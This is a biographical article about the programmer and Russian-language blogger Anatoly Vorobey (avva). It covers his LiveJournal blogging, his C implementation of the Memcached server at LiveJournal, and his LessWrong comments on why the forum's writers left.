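# Anatoly Vorobey (avva): programmer and Russian-language blogger

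## Who is Anatoly Vorobey, and how did he become known as avva?

Anatoly Vorobey is a programmer who blogs in Russian under the user name avva. He worked for LiveJournal, an American blogging site that became a main venue for Russian-language blogging, and rewrote its program Memcached in C. Memcached reduces the load on a website's database by keeping often-used data in memory. English-speaking readers may also know his comments on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

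In February 2007, Anna Arutunyan, an editor at the Moscow News, spoke to Vorobey for The Nation's *In Russia's Blogosphere, Anything Goes*. She described him as a Russian programmer in Jerusalem who blogged in English and Russian and had worked on the LiveJournal team "while being one of its best-read bloggers". The article does not cover his education, his move to Israel or the start of his journal. Dated public accounts of these, of his jobs after LiveJournal and of his writing on Facebook are hard to find, though LiveJournal itself, where he found his readers, is much better documented.

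### How LiveJournal worked

Brad Fitzpatrick, an American programmer, started LiveJournal in April 1999 to keep high-school friends up to date on what he was doing, and its design partly reflected that purpose. Each user has a journal, a page of dated entries with the newest at the top. A user who likes someone else's journal can add its author to a friends list. New entries by everyone on the list appear together on the user's friends page.

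The word "friend" is slightly misleading, because you can add people without their consent and they don't have to add you back. Adding someone works more like a subscription, although it also lets them read any entries you restrict to friends.

LiveJournal readers can comment on an entry or reply to one another's comments. The site indents each reply beneath the comment it answers, so people can follow the branches of a long discussion separately. Every comment shows its author's user name and links to their journal, so someone who argues well under other people's entries gains readers. Regulars also come to know one another by user name. LiveJournal readers first knew Vorobey as avva, and learned his real name only if they looked for it.

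Fitzpatrick's company, Danga Interactive, ran LiveJournal until January 2005, when the blogging-software firm Six Apart bought Danga. In October 2006 Six Apart licensed a Russian media company, SUP, to serve the users who wrote in Cyrillic, and many of them objected. Global Voices' *Russia* (2006) reported a poll of LiveJournal users in which over half of respondents opposed SUP's arrival and 8.5 percent considered the changes positive. People chose whether to answer, so the figures are better evidence of how heated the argument was than of what the average user thought. Some protesters organized a "virtual exodus" of Russian accounts to Trinidad and Tobago, with the stated aim of making that country the leader of the world internet. SUP bought all of LiveJournal in 2007 and moved some of its operations to Russian offices from 2009.

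### Why Russians argued there

Blogging in Russian started more or less as a game. Gorny (2004), in *Russian LiveJournal*, traced it to Roman Leibov, who taught at the University of Tartu in Estonia. Two Russians had opened LiveJournal accounts in late 1999 but barely used them. Leibov began in February 2001 and made 18 entries on the first day, including a pun, a dream, a rumour, a poem by Pushkin and a sketch about his wife and a cat. He also gave the ordinary entry about one's day its Russian name, *lytdybr*, which is what you get if you type *dnevnik*, Russian for "diary", with the keyboard set to English.

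The people who followed Leibov were mostly internet professionals, and by Gorny's account they wrote for fun and to play with one another, seldom for work. In a Russian LiveJournal like avva, one person wrote about whatever was on their mind, so the same blog could include puns, politics and stories about a cat.

Russian-language LiveJournal grew quickly. Gorny reported that the site had 48,000 users in Russia in April 2004, which put the country fourth after the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Gorny also cited a rough estimate of 2,000 Russian-speaking users elsewhere, with Israel among the main countries. That looks low for a language with so many speakers abroad, but if it is roughly right, someone blogging in Russian from Jerusalem belonged to a small minority. By early 2007, according to Arutunyan, 700,000 of LiveJournal's 12 million users posted in Cyrillic, second only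 to the number writing in English. The first count is by country and the second by alphabet, but that difference can't account for so large a gap.

Global Voices' *Introduction to Russian Blogosphere* (2006) described the Russian blogosphere as a huge playground and often a battleground, far bigger than the group who blogged about Russia in English.

The usual explanation for this activity is the state of the Russian media. In Reuters' *Russians do in blogs what few can in media* (2006), the blogger and sociologist Ekaterina Alyabyeva argued that people in the West don't need an extra place to discuss politics or books because civil society already provides one, while in Russia the press did not. Ilya Yashin, who led the youth movement of the liberal party Yabloko, similarly told Arutunyan that if the speaker of parliament says parliament is no place for political discussion, the discussion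 will go somewhere else. In *The Story of Livejournal*, a thesis based on news articles, academic papers and interviews with experts on Russian blogs, Dragileva (2009) also concluded that LiveJournal began as a tool of the intellectual elite and that Russians more broadly then used blogging to make up for institutions they lacked, including free media.

Vorobey had a different explanation. He told Arutunyan that even Russian users without a thousand friends read fifty to sixty people on average, more than Americans did. Multiplying that by "hundreds of thousands of people", he said, produced the unusual media world that Russians then had. Fitzpatrick, who had visited Moscow the previous October, had noticed the same contrast. He said LiveJournal in America was "lots of people writing to ten people", whereas Russian journals could have thousands of readers.

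Every subscription links one reader to one author, so if the average user follows 55 journals, the average journal also has 55 followers (ignoring links that lead out of the Russian-speaking part of the site). That is between five and six times Fitzpatrick's American figure. With 700,000 users, it comes to about 38 million links. The calculation is only illustrative, because many accounts must have been dormant and Arutunyan's article does not give the basis for Vorobey's average. The links were also very unevenly spread. Most journals would have had far fewer than 55 followers, and the few that Fitzpatrick was talking about would have had thousands.

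With so many links, a few reposts could spread news widely. In an example Arutunyan gives from December 2006, an obscure religious news site reported that an Orthodox priest and his family had died in a fire in a village in the Tver region, allegedly at the hands of drunks the priest had campaigned against. A few LiveJournal users reposted the story, and it became national news.

The two explanations are compatible. A weak press gives people a reason to argue online, but it doesn't explain why they would all do it on one site, where a single writer can gather thousands of readers. Scattered forums would have been enough for complaining about the government. Explaining the concentration requires something like Vorobey's dense web of friends lists. Arutunyan seems to have agreed, since the article insists that the Russian LiveJournal was more than a way around censorship.

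### What he wrote about

Much of Arutunyan's article is about people who used LiveJournal for politics: organizers of street protests, nationalists, and campaigners in a murder case. Vorobey caught the attention of Languagehat, an English-language blog about languages, especially Russian, with a different kind of post.

In one of them, according to Languagehat's *Missing Words*, Vorobey asked his readers which words they knew from one language and missed in another, and gave three examples of his own. He missed the English noun *mind* when using Russian or Hebrew. In both English and Russian, he missed the Hebrew *stam*, which roughly means "simply" or "just" but has many other uses. He also missed the Russian *ved'* in English, where one has to use "you see", "after all" or "isn't it?" depending on the sentence.

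The post probably dates from 2005, since a commenter at Languagehat mentions a discussion of the "most untranslatable words" from June of the year before, and that story circulated online in the summer of 2004. It is a good example of how such a journal drew people in. Vorobey gives small, precise examples from the three languages he moved between, and anybody who speaks two languages can add to them without knowing any linguistics. Two of the three are little words that show how a speaker means a sentence to be taken, rather than names for things. Bilingual people tend to miss such words most in their other language and find them hardest to explain.

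His readers replied in Russian with what Languagehat called "lots of interesting suggestions". The question then started a second thread, in English, under Languagehat's own post. One person there proposed the Hebrew *davka*, often mentioned with *stam*, for things that happen as if to spite you, as when a car makes odd noises all day and then, *davka*, runs perfectly at the mechanic's. Another thought the English conjunction "for" came close to *ved'*, because it also introduces an explanation and sounds a little old-fashioned. Some commenters criticized *mind* itself. A Swedish speaker complained that it took up a whole page in a big English–Swedish dictionary, and said that writers of English ought to be more precise.

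Vorobey sometimes describes his more obscure posts as "unlikely to be of interest to anyone", according to Languagehat's *Missing Text*. Languagehat borrows the disclaimer to introduce a comparison of two editions of Natalya Baranskaya's story *A Week Like Any Other*. In the 1969 original, the heroine reads a magazine on her way to work, and the text names the story she is reading, by Vasily Aksyonov. A 1981 reprint leaves the name out, and Languagehat concludes that this was because Aksyonov had fallen into disgrace in the meantime. The example suggests that Vorobey's obscure posts also pursue narrow questions that he finds hard to leave alone.

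### How widely read?

Arutunyan gave no figure for "one of its best-read bloggers", so the phrase doesn't show how high Vorobey ranked or how readership was measured. LiveJournal showed how many users had added an author to their friends lists, but that count included inactive accounts and missed people who read without an account. The search engine Yandex published a list of the most popular bloggers in Russia. Arutunyan mentions that the nationalist writer Konstantin Krylov was often in its top ten, but gives no place on it for Vorobey.

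Even the wider of those groups drew many comments. In *Comment-Based Discussion Communities in the Russian LiveJournal and Their Topical Coherence*, Nikolenko (2014) studied 17,386 posts by the top 2,000 LiveJournal bloggers and more than 520,000 comments, or about 30 comments a post. He used data on who commented alongside whom to identify discussion communities, and found that they formed mainly around particular authors and less around shared topics.

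The study covers the group as a whole, so it cannot settle where avva stood within it. It does suggest that people on the Russian LiveJournal largely came for the author, which would explain how a journal could move from Hebrew adverbs to matters of interest to nobody and keep its readers. Languagehat's post on missing words adds a little more evidence, since it mentions "Avva" without introduction, as if readers probably knew him already. Together with Arutunyan's description, this is enough to call him well known among people who followed Russian blogs in the mid-2000s, but not to give him a rank or estimate his readership.

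That public later shrank. By the end of the decade, newer social networks had largely replaced LiveJournal as the main place for Russians to talk online. Many well-known bloggers, most of them writers, then left after the site changed its terms, in part to transfer the copyright in everything published there to the platform, according to *The life and death of the Russian blog*, published by ZOiS, a Berlin institute for East European studies. The novelist Boris Akunin declared the site dead in April 2017.

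Vorobey seems to have kept writing after Arutunyan's article. Languagehat's remark about the recondite posts is in the present tense and dates from at least nine years later, since the comments beneath it mention a Moscow railway line that opened to passengers in 2016.

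## What did he build at LiveJournal?

LiveJournal assembled each page when someone requested it, because a friends page depended on whom its owner had added and each entry could have its own limit on who could read it. Both of Vorobey's larger documented jobs there arose from this. In 2001 he was working out how one page could show entries in several alphabets. From 2003 he worked on Memcached, which kept the databases from running the same queries for every visitor.

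### Several alphabets on one page

In December 2001 Vorobey was in charge of moving LiveJournal to UTF-8, a way of storing text that covers every script, and he asked a Unicode mailing list for advice. He explained in *converting a large website to Unicode* (Vorobey, 2001) that the site had over 300,000 active users and stored whatever bytes their browsers sent. That was fine for the Americans, who were the large majority. Other users wrote in various older encodings, where the same byte could stand for a Cyrillic letter or an accented French one. A web page uses one encoding at a time, so anyone with both Russian and French friends would see some of their entries as gibberish.

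He planned to produce every page in UTF-8 so that browsers would send new text in UTF-8 too. Old entries were harder because the database didn't record their encodings. He meant to mark each entry and comment as UTF-8 or not, and to let users declare the encoding of their old text so that the site could convert it on the fly. If a user declared nothing, the site would show the old text only if it was plain ASCII (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation).

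He was most bothered by small pieces of text, such as user names, biographies and to-do lists, which were stored in a dozen or two places in the database. Adding a marker to each would have bloated the database. One idea he raised was to test whether a piece of text was valid UTF-8 and treat it as old if it wasn't. This should work well for Russian, because UTF-8 stores a Cyrillic letter as two bytes, and the second comes from a range that the usual Russian encodings hardly use for letters. Nearly any Russian word stored in one of those encodings would therefore fail the test.

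There seems to be no public account of which solution he chose or how much of the conversion he wrote himself. By November 2004 the site supported more than 20 languages, according to USENIX's announcement of Fitzpatrick's talk *LiveJournal's Backend and memcached*.

### The load on the databases

LiveJournal was serving over 20 million dynamic pages a day to a million users when Fitzpatrick's company developed Memcached, according to the project's own description, which High Scalability's *Product* reproduces. That averages about 230 a second. A blog post, *memcached* (2005), repeated the figure in February 2005, but the site's traffic had long since passed it. Fitzpatrick's slides for an April 2004 talk, *Inside LiveJournal's Backend* (2004), give 40 to 50 million a day, with 700 to 800 a second at peak hours. The July 2004 version gives more than 50 million a day and over 1,000 a second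 at peak.

Adding database servers that each hold a copy of the data eventually stops helping a growing site, as the July slides show. If one server handles 500 reads and 200 writes a second, adding a second cuts the reads to 250 each, but both must still carry out all 200 writes to keep their data identical. As the site grows, writes take up more of every server's capacity. The slides' example ends with many servers that each perform 400 writes and 3 reads a second. LiveJournal avoided this by dividing its users among separate groups of databases, but it was still fetching the same popular items repeatedly.

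A cache, a fast temporary store, would deal with the repetition, but it was difficult to find a place for it. Fitzpatrick recalled in *Distributed Caching with Memcached* that each of LiveJournal's web servers ran 30 to 50 Perl processes, which could not share data in memory. Even if they could have, each of the more than 40 machines would have built up its own copy of the same data.

### Fitzpatrick's prototype and Vorobey's server

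Fitzpatrick had the idea in the shower around noon one day in May 2003. Any machine with spare memory would run a small program that held cached data, and the site would treat all these caches as one big table. He wrote about it in his journal that night, in *weather, running, distributed cache daemon*. He already had a working version, with about 100 lines of code for the server and 80 for the client, which the website uses to reach the servers. He did not yet know how much disk access it would save.

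This prototype was in Perl, and Fitzpatrick later called it "laughably slow and bloated". Perl wasted the memory the program was meant to use and could not handle huge numbers of network connections. Vorobey rewrote the server in C. He must have worked quickly, since memcached's *ChangeLog* (2005) lists another programmer, Evan Martin, tidying the C files on 13 June, about three weeks after Fitzpatrick had the idea in the shower.

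An early copy of the C program's main source file, *memcached* by Vorobey and Fitzpatrick (2003), lists both men as authors, with Vorobey first, and so does memcached's *AUTHORS* file. The source file also has a stamp with the date 24 April 2004 and the user name avva, but the stamp records only who made the latest change, the file's 47th revision. According to the change log, avva added an option that day that lets the program save a larger snapshot of its memory if it crashes.

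The log lists seven changes by Vorobey between August 2003 and April 2004, mostly to do with connections, security and crashes. It doesn't show his share of the work, because it begins after the rewrite and many of its early entries have no name attached. Fitzpatrick alone holds the copyright in the Perl client, *Cache::Memcached* (2003). His article also thanks Vorobey for "all of his hard work on the Memcached server".

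Most likely, Fitzpatrick supplied the idea, the prototype and the client, and Vorobey wrote most of the early C server with contributions from Fitzpatrick. Popular accounts often leave Vorobey out. For Memcached's tenth anniversary, UW CSE's *Ars Technica* (2013), from the computer science department where Fitzpatrick had studied, quoted an article that says Fitzpatrick wrote Memcached. That fairly describes who invented it, but other websites went on to install the C version.

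### Finding a value

Memcached stores pairs of keys and values. A key is a short name, such as "user 839", and the value is whatever data the website stores under it. To find a value, the client first calculates which server holds it, without querying any of the servers.

The July slides give an example with three servers that share seven numbered buckets in proportion to their memory. The 1 GB server has buckets 0 and 1, the 2 GB server has 2 to 5, and the 512 MB server has 6. The client runs the key through a hash function, which turns any text into a number and always gives the same number for the same text. Say the result is 383,472. The client divides by seven and takes the remainder, 5, so the request goes to the 2 GB server. (The slide gives the remainder as 6, which would send it to the smallest server instead.)

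The chosen server then hashes the key again to find a position in its own table. There it searches a short list for the exact key and returns the value. If the key isn't there, the website queries the database and stores the answer in Memcached for the next reader. When memory runs out, the server makes room by dropping items that nobody has requested for a long time.

The servers never communicate with one another, so a site can add memory wherever it has some to spare. LiveJournal ran 28 copies of the program on ten machines, which together held 30 GB of data. If one machine fails, the site can treat the keys stored there as missing and get that data from the databases instead.

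Memcached answered between 90 and 93 percent of LiveJournal's reads. Out of every 1,000 reads, that left 100 for the database at the lower rate and 70 at the higher, almost a third fewer. Fitzpatrick warned in the slides that the number of database queries had not necessarily fallen by the same percentage, since one query can fetch three records that would count as three separate hits in Memcached. Every write also still had to reach the database, and Fitzpatrick described LiveJournal as "incredibly write-heavy". The project's claim that Memcached cut the database load "to almost nothing" is therefore hard to take literally.

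### Memory and connections

The early C server used the standard system routine to allocate memory for each item and free it afterwards. Because items varied in size, after about a week the free memory was scattered in gaps, and the program spent so much time searching for usable ones that it slowed to a stop.

In September 2003, a user asked on the mailing list how the replacement worked. Vorobey replied in *Memory Management* (2003) that there was no documentation yet, and then explained the design. The server takes memory from the system in 1 MB slabs and cuts each slab into chunks of one fixed size. The available sizes double from 64 bytes up to 1 MB, so a 100-byte item goes into a 128-byte chunk. If no chunk of that size is free, the server cuts up another slab or, once it has reached its memory limit, throws out the least recently used item in the same size class. Any free chunk fits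 any item in its class, so unusable gaps can't build up between chunks. With this scheme, LiveJournal's servers ran for four or five months at a time.

This design wastes space inside the chunks. Vorobey gave the example of a site with hundreds of thousands of items of exactly 120 bytes. Each needs a little extra room for bookkeeping, which pushes it just past 128 bytes and into a 256-byte chunk, so almost half the memory is wasted. In *new memcached memory layout*, Fitzpatrick reported somewhat less waste on real data, 30 to 35 percent of the memory across 41 GB from LiveJournal. If sizes were spread evenly within each class, the figure would be 25 percent, so LiveJournal's items presumably tended to be only a little too big for the class below.

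Vorobey also pointed out that the server divided its memory among the size classes in its first few hours and then never changed the division. If a site stored mostly small items on the first day and larger ones later, the server would have few chunks for the larger ones and would discard them early. He was working on a way to move slabs from one class to another, and the source file of April 2004 has a command for it. Fitzpatrick wanted a more radical change, storing every item as a chain of 64-byte pieces with no size classes. The program evidently kept size classes, because change-log entries from 2006 and 2008 still refer to slab classes. The documentation in later packages included Vorobey's email, with an addition by another developer, as Norbye and Vorobey's *Memory Management* (2003).

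The server also had to handle hundreds of web processes at once, using a single thread that did one thing at a time. The libevent library reports which connections have something to read or are ready for more output. The server records the state of each connection, such as waiting for a command or halfway through sending a reply. It does as much as it can for one connection without waiting, updates the record and moves on to the next. A client that stalls in the middle of a request doesn't delay the others, and uses only about 5 KB of memory, according to a comment in the code. The default limit is 1,024 connections, to keep their total near 5 MB.

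In September 2003, for example, Vorobey changed how the server accepts connections. In one mode, Linux notifies the server of waiting connections only once. If three arrive together and the server accepts only one, the other two may be left waiting, so he made it accept all waiting connections after each notification.

### Keeping the copies correct

Suppose somebody corrects the title of a journal entry. The database now has the new title, but Memcached isn't connected to it and keeps returning the old one. Fitzpatrick's solution was for the website's code to update both whenever it saves something. Linux Pro Magazine's *Speed up your web server with memcached distributed caching* takes the same approach in its tutorial. The code can instead delete the cached copy, so that the next request gets the new title from the database.

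This can fail when two processes overlap. Process A might find nothing in the cache, read the old title from the database and then be delayed. Meanwhile, process B saves the new title and deletes the key from the cache. When A resumes, it stores the old title, which may stay there for a long time. In July 2003 the developers gave the delete command an optional waiting period, during which the server rejects "add" commands for that key. This keeps the old title out of the cache if A uses "add" to store it.

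In December 2003 Vorobey added flush_all, a command for throwing out everything the server has stored. The source file shows that the server records the current time when it receives the command. From then on, when someone requests an item that was last stored or refreshed before that time, the server treats it as missing. This avoids deleting the items one by one, which could take a while with millions of them.

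The trick had a bug. The old items were still in the table, and the "add" command, which is supposed to store a value only if the key is absent, did not check them against the recorded time. It would find the old item and did not store the new one. Worse, the attempt made the old item valid again. Don MacAskill of the photo-sharing site SmugMug sent in a fix, which went into the April 2005 release.

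### Memcached after LiveJournal

Other sites soon adopted the program, including Slashdot and Wikipedia. Facebook was the largest early adopter to contribute code. Memcached's *ChangeLog* (2007) credits Facebook engineer Steven Grimm with three changes in 2006: a faster hash function, a table that grows with the number of items, and support for several threads, which let the server use more than one processor at a time. By 2013, Facebook's installation had to handle more than a billion reads a second, according to a summary of *Scaling Memcache at Facebook* (2013).

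Vorobey's name appears in that log only once after April 2004, in a March 2006 entry describing an old patch that Fitzpatrick had finally got round to including. The patch concerned buckets, apparently part of a system for managing which server was responsible for which keys. This seems to be the feature that a later maintainer, known as Dormando, removed in September 2008 with the comment "Incomplete/etc." in memcached's later *ChangeLog*.

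Dormando has since changed a good deal more. A more elaborate rule replaced that of dropping the least recently used item and became the default in version 1.5.0, as Dormando (2018) explained in *Replacing the cache replacement algorithm in memcached*. Memcached now also has a built-in proxy, described in Dormando's *Introduction* (2024), which can choose the right server for the client, so websites no longer have to calculate which one to use.

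Memcached is still active. Its website lists Netflix as a supporter and dates the latest release, 1.6.45, to 9 July 2026. Jason McIntosh wrote about the program's evolution for the Linux news site LWN in February 2025, and both Fitzpatrick and Dormando replied in LWN's *Comments on "The evolution of Memcached"* (2025). Fitzpatrick was pleased to find it "still kicking". Dormando mostly defended a newer feature that moves rarely used data from memory to disk, which contrasts with Fitzpatrick's first rule for running LiveJournal twenty years earlier, to avoid disks.

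## How did he take part in LessWrong, and what has he written about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, founded the LessWrong forum in 2009. He wrote much of its early content, a long series of essays known as the Sequences, about how people reason and go wrong. The rationalist community is the people and blogs that grew up around the forum. Some members also meet in person, at local meetups or at workshops run by CFAR, an organization that teaches reasoning skills.

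Like LiveJournal, the forum had posts with branching threads of comments underneath. But everybody posted to the same few pages, and readers voted each post and comment up or down. The votes added up to the author's karma, a public score. The most polished essays went into a section called Main, where each vote counted ten times, and less polished ones went into Discussion. Anyone could share passing thoughts by commenting in open threads, without writing a post.

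The LessWrong account Anatoly_Vorobey is very probably his. It has his full name, and its owner announced meetups in Israel and claimed to know how much programming a redesign of the site would take. The account's comments range from a few words to a long analysis of why people were leaving the site.

### Harry Potter and parallel lines

Several of the comments concern *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky in which Harry tries to apply science to magic. Vorobey was discussing the last chapters as they came out, so these comments date from about February 2015. In one, he thought the villain, Professor Quirrell, had staged a battle among the teachers to make Harry use up whatever help he was hiding. His reasons were that Quirrell controlled when Harry arrived and could easily have got Snape out of the way beforehand.

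He also looked for a flaw in Quirrell's plan. Quirrell had questioned Harry in Parseltongue, a snake language in which the novel's characters can't lie, but hadn't asked whether Harry had other help that Quirrell didn't know about. Harry had promised not to call for help, but that didn't rule out help already on its way. Another pupil, Cedric Diggory, might have travelled back in time and be following them under a second invisibility cloak. Vorobey called this "just about possible" and hoped it was true.

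He also posted a quotation from the classical scholar Denys Page mocking what Page called the "Remotely Conceivable Alternative", a suggestion that goes against the obvious meaning of the facts and that nobody can prove or disprove. The next chapter could, however, disprove the theory about Cedric.

His comments on mathematics are blunter. When someone wrote that Euclid's fifth postulate intuitively means that parallel lines do not intersect, Vorobey borrowed a joke from the cartoon *Futurama* and told them that this was bad and they should feel bad. He then asked what they thought the definition of parallel lines was. Parallel lines, by definition, do not intersect in any geometry.

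The postulate is about when lines do meet. If a third line crosses two others and the inner angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees, the two lines will meet on that side if you extend them far enough. So you can draw only one parallel to a given line through a point off that line. In hyperbolic geometry, where the postulate is false, you can draw infinitely many, and none of them meets the line. Vorobey was right about the definition, but he exaggerated when he said the postulate was about something completely different, because it determines how many parallels there are.

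He was more encouraging to someone who apparently had a laborious scheme for checking their own proofs. Vorobey advised against it because the drudgery would put them off and distract them from the real content. He thought people usually know whether their proof is solid, and can ask on the question-and-answer site Mathematics Stack Exchange when they don't.

His notes about meetups are purely practical. In one, he asked the forum to add Tel Aviv to its list of regular meetups because the group there had been meeting on a schedule for a while. In another, he reported that an event had moved from Herzliya to Tel Aviv and that the link to its Facebook page still worked. He evidently helped publicize the group, but the notes don't show where he lived.

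### Why people stopped posting

By the mid-2010s many of LessWrong's best-known writers had left. Yudkowsky was posting on Facebook, and Scott Alexander, who had written on the forum as Yvain, had a popular blog, Slate Star Codex. In *LessWrong 2.0* (December 2015), the user Vaniver proposed either rebuilding the site or closing it to new posts. One user quoted there had found only seven people with more than 100 karma from the previous 30 days. The site still had about 7,700 visits a day that year, according to figures in the comments, so it was losing writers faster than readers, though many of the visitors may have come for the old essays.

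Vorobey's longest comment is about this problem. He must have written it between about 2013 and 2017, because he looks back on the site's first four or five years and proposes changes to the software that LessWrong replaced in 2017.

He began with where people had gone. They had moved to personal blogs and Tumblr pages, where they owned their space and controlled what happened in it, and had not set up a new group blog or a section of Reddit. He thought this was because three worries put people off posting on LessWrong:

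- They fretted about the reaction, including votes and the number of comments.
- They expected readers to compare their post with everyone else's. A post on a shared page makes a claim on everybody's attention, and people who had often thought they could have done without someone else's post imagined others thinking the same of theirs.
- They feared mean or exhausting comments. Years of competing for status had produced what Vorobey called "a culture of ruthlessness and sea-lawyering", meaning endless quibbling over technicalities.

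Moving to a less demanding part of the site helped only for a while. People who were nervous about posting to Main used Discussion instead, until everyone did and Main languished. Then Discussion began to feel just as demanding, and they retreated to the open threads, which grew until they were unpleasant to read. On a personal blog, nobody compares your post with another author's post above it. You may still worry about the reaction, but there are no downvotes and you can block unpleasant commenters.

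Vorobey also explained why the forum had thrived for years, even though all of this could have put people off from the start. He wrote that early enthusiasm had outweighed the discomfort, because people wanted to be part of an exciting new community and felt that their posts would help shape it. Later, the regulars had made connections elsewhere, the site had a pecking order, and nobody had read all of its huge backlog of posts. People became less motivated to post, he wrote, while the discouragement stayed the same.

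That last part doesn't quite fit with the rest, because if years of status games had made the comments harsher, the discouragement must have grown too. But the argument doesn't depend on the discouragement staying constant, since people would stop posting even sooner if enthusiasm fell while comments got worse.

Other users described much the same experience in the discussion under *LessWrong 2.0*. One of them, jefftk, explained that people preferred Facebook because they could post anything from an odd thought to a long essay, got friendlier comments, and could block anyone who annoyed them. Nornagest remembered Yudkowsky and other leading contributors complaining that the forum had become unpleasantly nitpicky. Viliam suspected that people felt safer posting mathematics because there is nothing to disagree with in a correctly solved equation. (Vorobey's reply about parallel lines shows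 what could happen to the incorrect kind.)

Vaniver gave different explanations. LessWrong had already done much of its job, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on AI, now had funding and publicity and no longer needed the forum to attract them. Perhaps there was also only so much to say about rationality. And people wrote less because they were unsure which topics belonged on the site, or in which section. These reasons would explain why people had less reason to write on LessWrong, but not why so many of them kept writing elsewhere, which is what Vorobey's explanation explains best.

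The user cousin_it, long one of the forum's ten highest-scoring contributors, blamed falling quality and argued that people come to a site for good posts, not for the freedom to post. Only Alexander could post on Slate Star Codex, yet each entry drew hundreds of comments. As a remedy, cousin_it proposed that editors choose one excellent post a week. But Slate Star Codex supports Vorobey's view at least as well, since Alexander wrote those posts on his own blog. Falling quality can explain why readers lost interest, but not why the good writers stopped contributing.

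Vorobey overstated the pattern when he wrote that *all* the exodus was to personal spaces. Commenters also mentioned a chat group, a Facebook group, a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their money or careers) and a Reddit section for readers of Slate Star Codex. Another Reddit section was set up to collect links from the scattered community, but its founder seemed to be the only person submitting anything.

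### A blog for every user

Vorobey thought it was useless to tell people not to fret and to post anyway. He proposed giving every user a personal blog on LessWrong, with an address such as vaniver.lesswrong.com. The whole site would still share one list of users. Each person would choose which blogs to follow and see their new posts together on one page. A blog's owner could ban people from it or switch off downvotes.

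Main would return as a special blog for the best posts. Anyone could nominate a post from a personal blog, and votes would decide each post's position, with older posts gradually sinking, as on the technology site Hacker News. A separate page would let people nominate and discuss links from other rationalist blogs. Vorobey acknowledged that this would need a lot of programming, but didn't think that made it impossible.

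He compared the reading list to Tumblr's, but the proposal also closely resembles LiveJournal, with its separate journals and friends page. The main additions are votes and a shared front page. Under Vaniver's post, another user, Shmi, didn't blame Yudkowsky, Alexander and the others for leaving, but complained that it was frustrating to follow them across blogs, Facebook, Reddit and Tumblr. Vorobey's design could have helped by giving writers their own space without making readers search for them.

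LessWrong announced an open beta of its new version in September 2017, and some of the features resemble his. Users have personal blogs, and selected posts appear on a front page or in a curated section. According to *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, users with more than 100 karma would be able to moderate comments on their personal blog posts, and those with more than 2,000 could moderate comments on all their posts. They first had to choose one of three moderation styles. "Easy Going" meant deleting only obvious spam and trolling, "Norm Enforcing" meant applying particular rules, and "Reign of Terror" meant deleting anything the author found annoying or counterproductive.

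Vorobey would have given every blog owner this control from the start. On the new site, people had to earn it through votes, and he thought votes were one of the things that put them off. There is no sign that the developers took the idea from him. Another user, Alicorn, also wanted authors to have some power to veto comments and commenters, and Facebook and personal blogs already gave them that power.

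A drawback of giving authors this much control is that they can remove criticism they would rather not answer, and LessWrong's users have continued to argue about this. In one dispute over a harsh comment, a user doubted that anybody could have made the same criticism as strongly without offending its target. A moderator replied that the site's position was that authors should be able to set different standards for their own posts, not that every discussion must be inoffensive.

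### Views on AI

None of these comments is about AI, and dated texts by Vorobey on the subject are hard to find on LiveJournal, Facebook or elsewhere. It is therefore unclear whether or when he began writing about it, and whether he accepts the rationalists' arguments about AI risk (the possibility that advanced AI causes severe harm, up to human extinction).

Taking part in LessWrong doesn't show what someone has written about AI. Richard_Kennaway, commenting under *LessWrong 2.0*, believed that Yudkowsky had founded the forum in the hope of finding a few people able to work on making AI safe, but plenty of others used it too. One commenter described its original purpose as spreading an "obsession with a particular flavor of AI apocalypse", but still wanted to keep it as a place to talk about interesting things with interesting people. Another complained that LessWrong had never become a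 place to develop or criticize Yudkowsky's ideas about AI, partly because Yudkowsky discouraged it.
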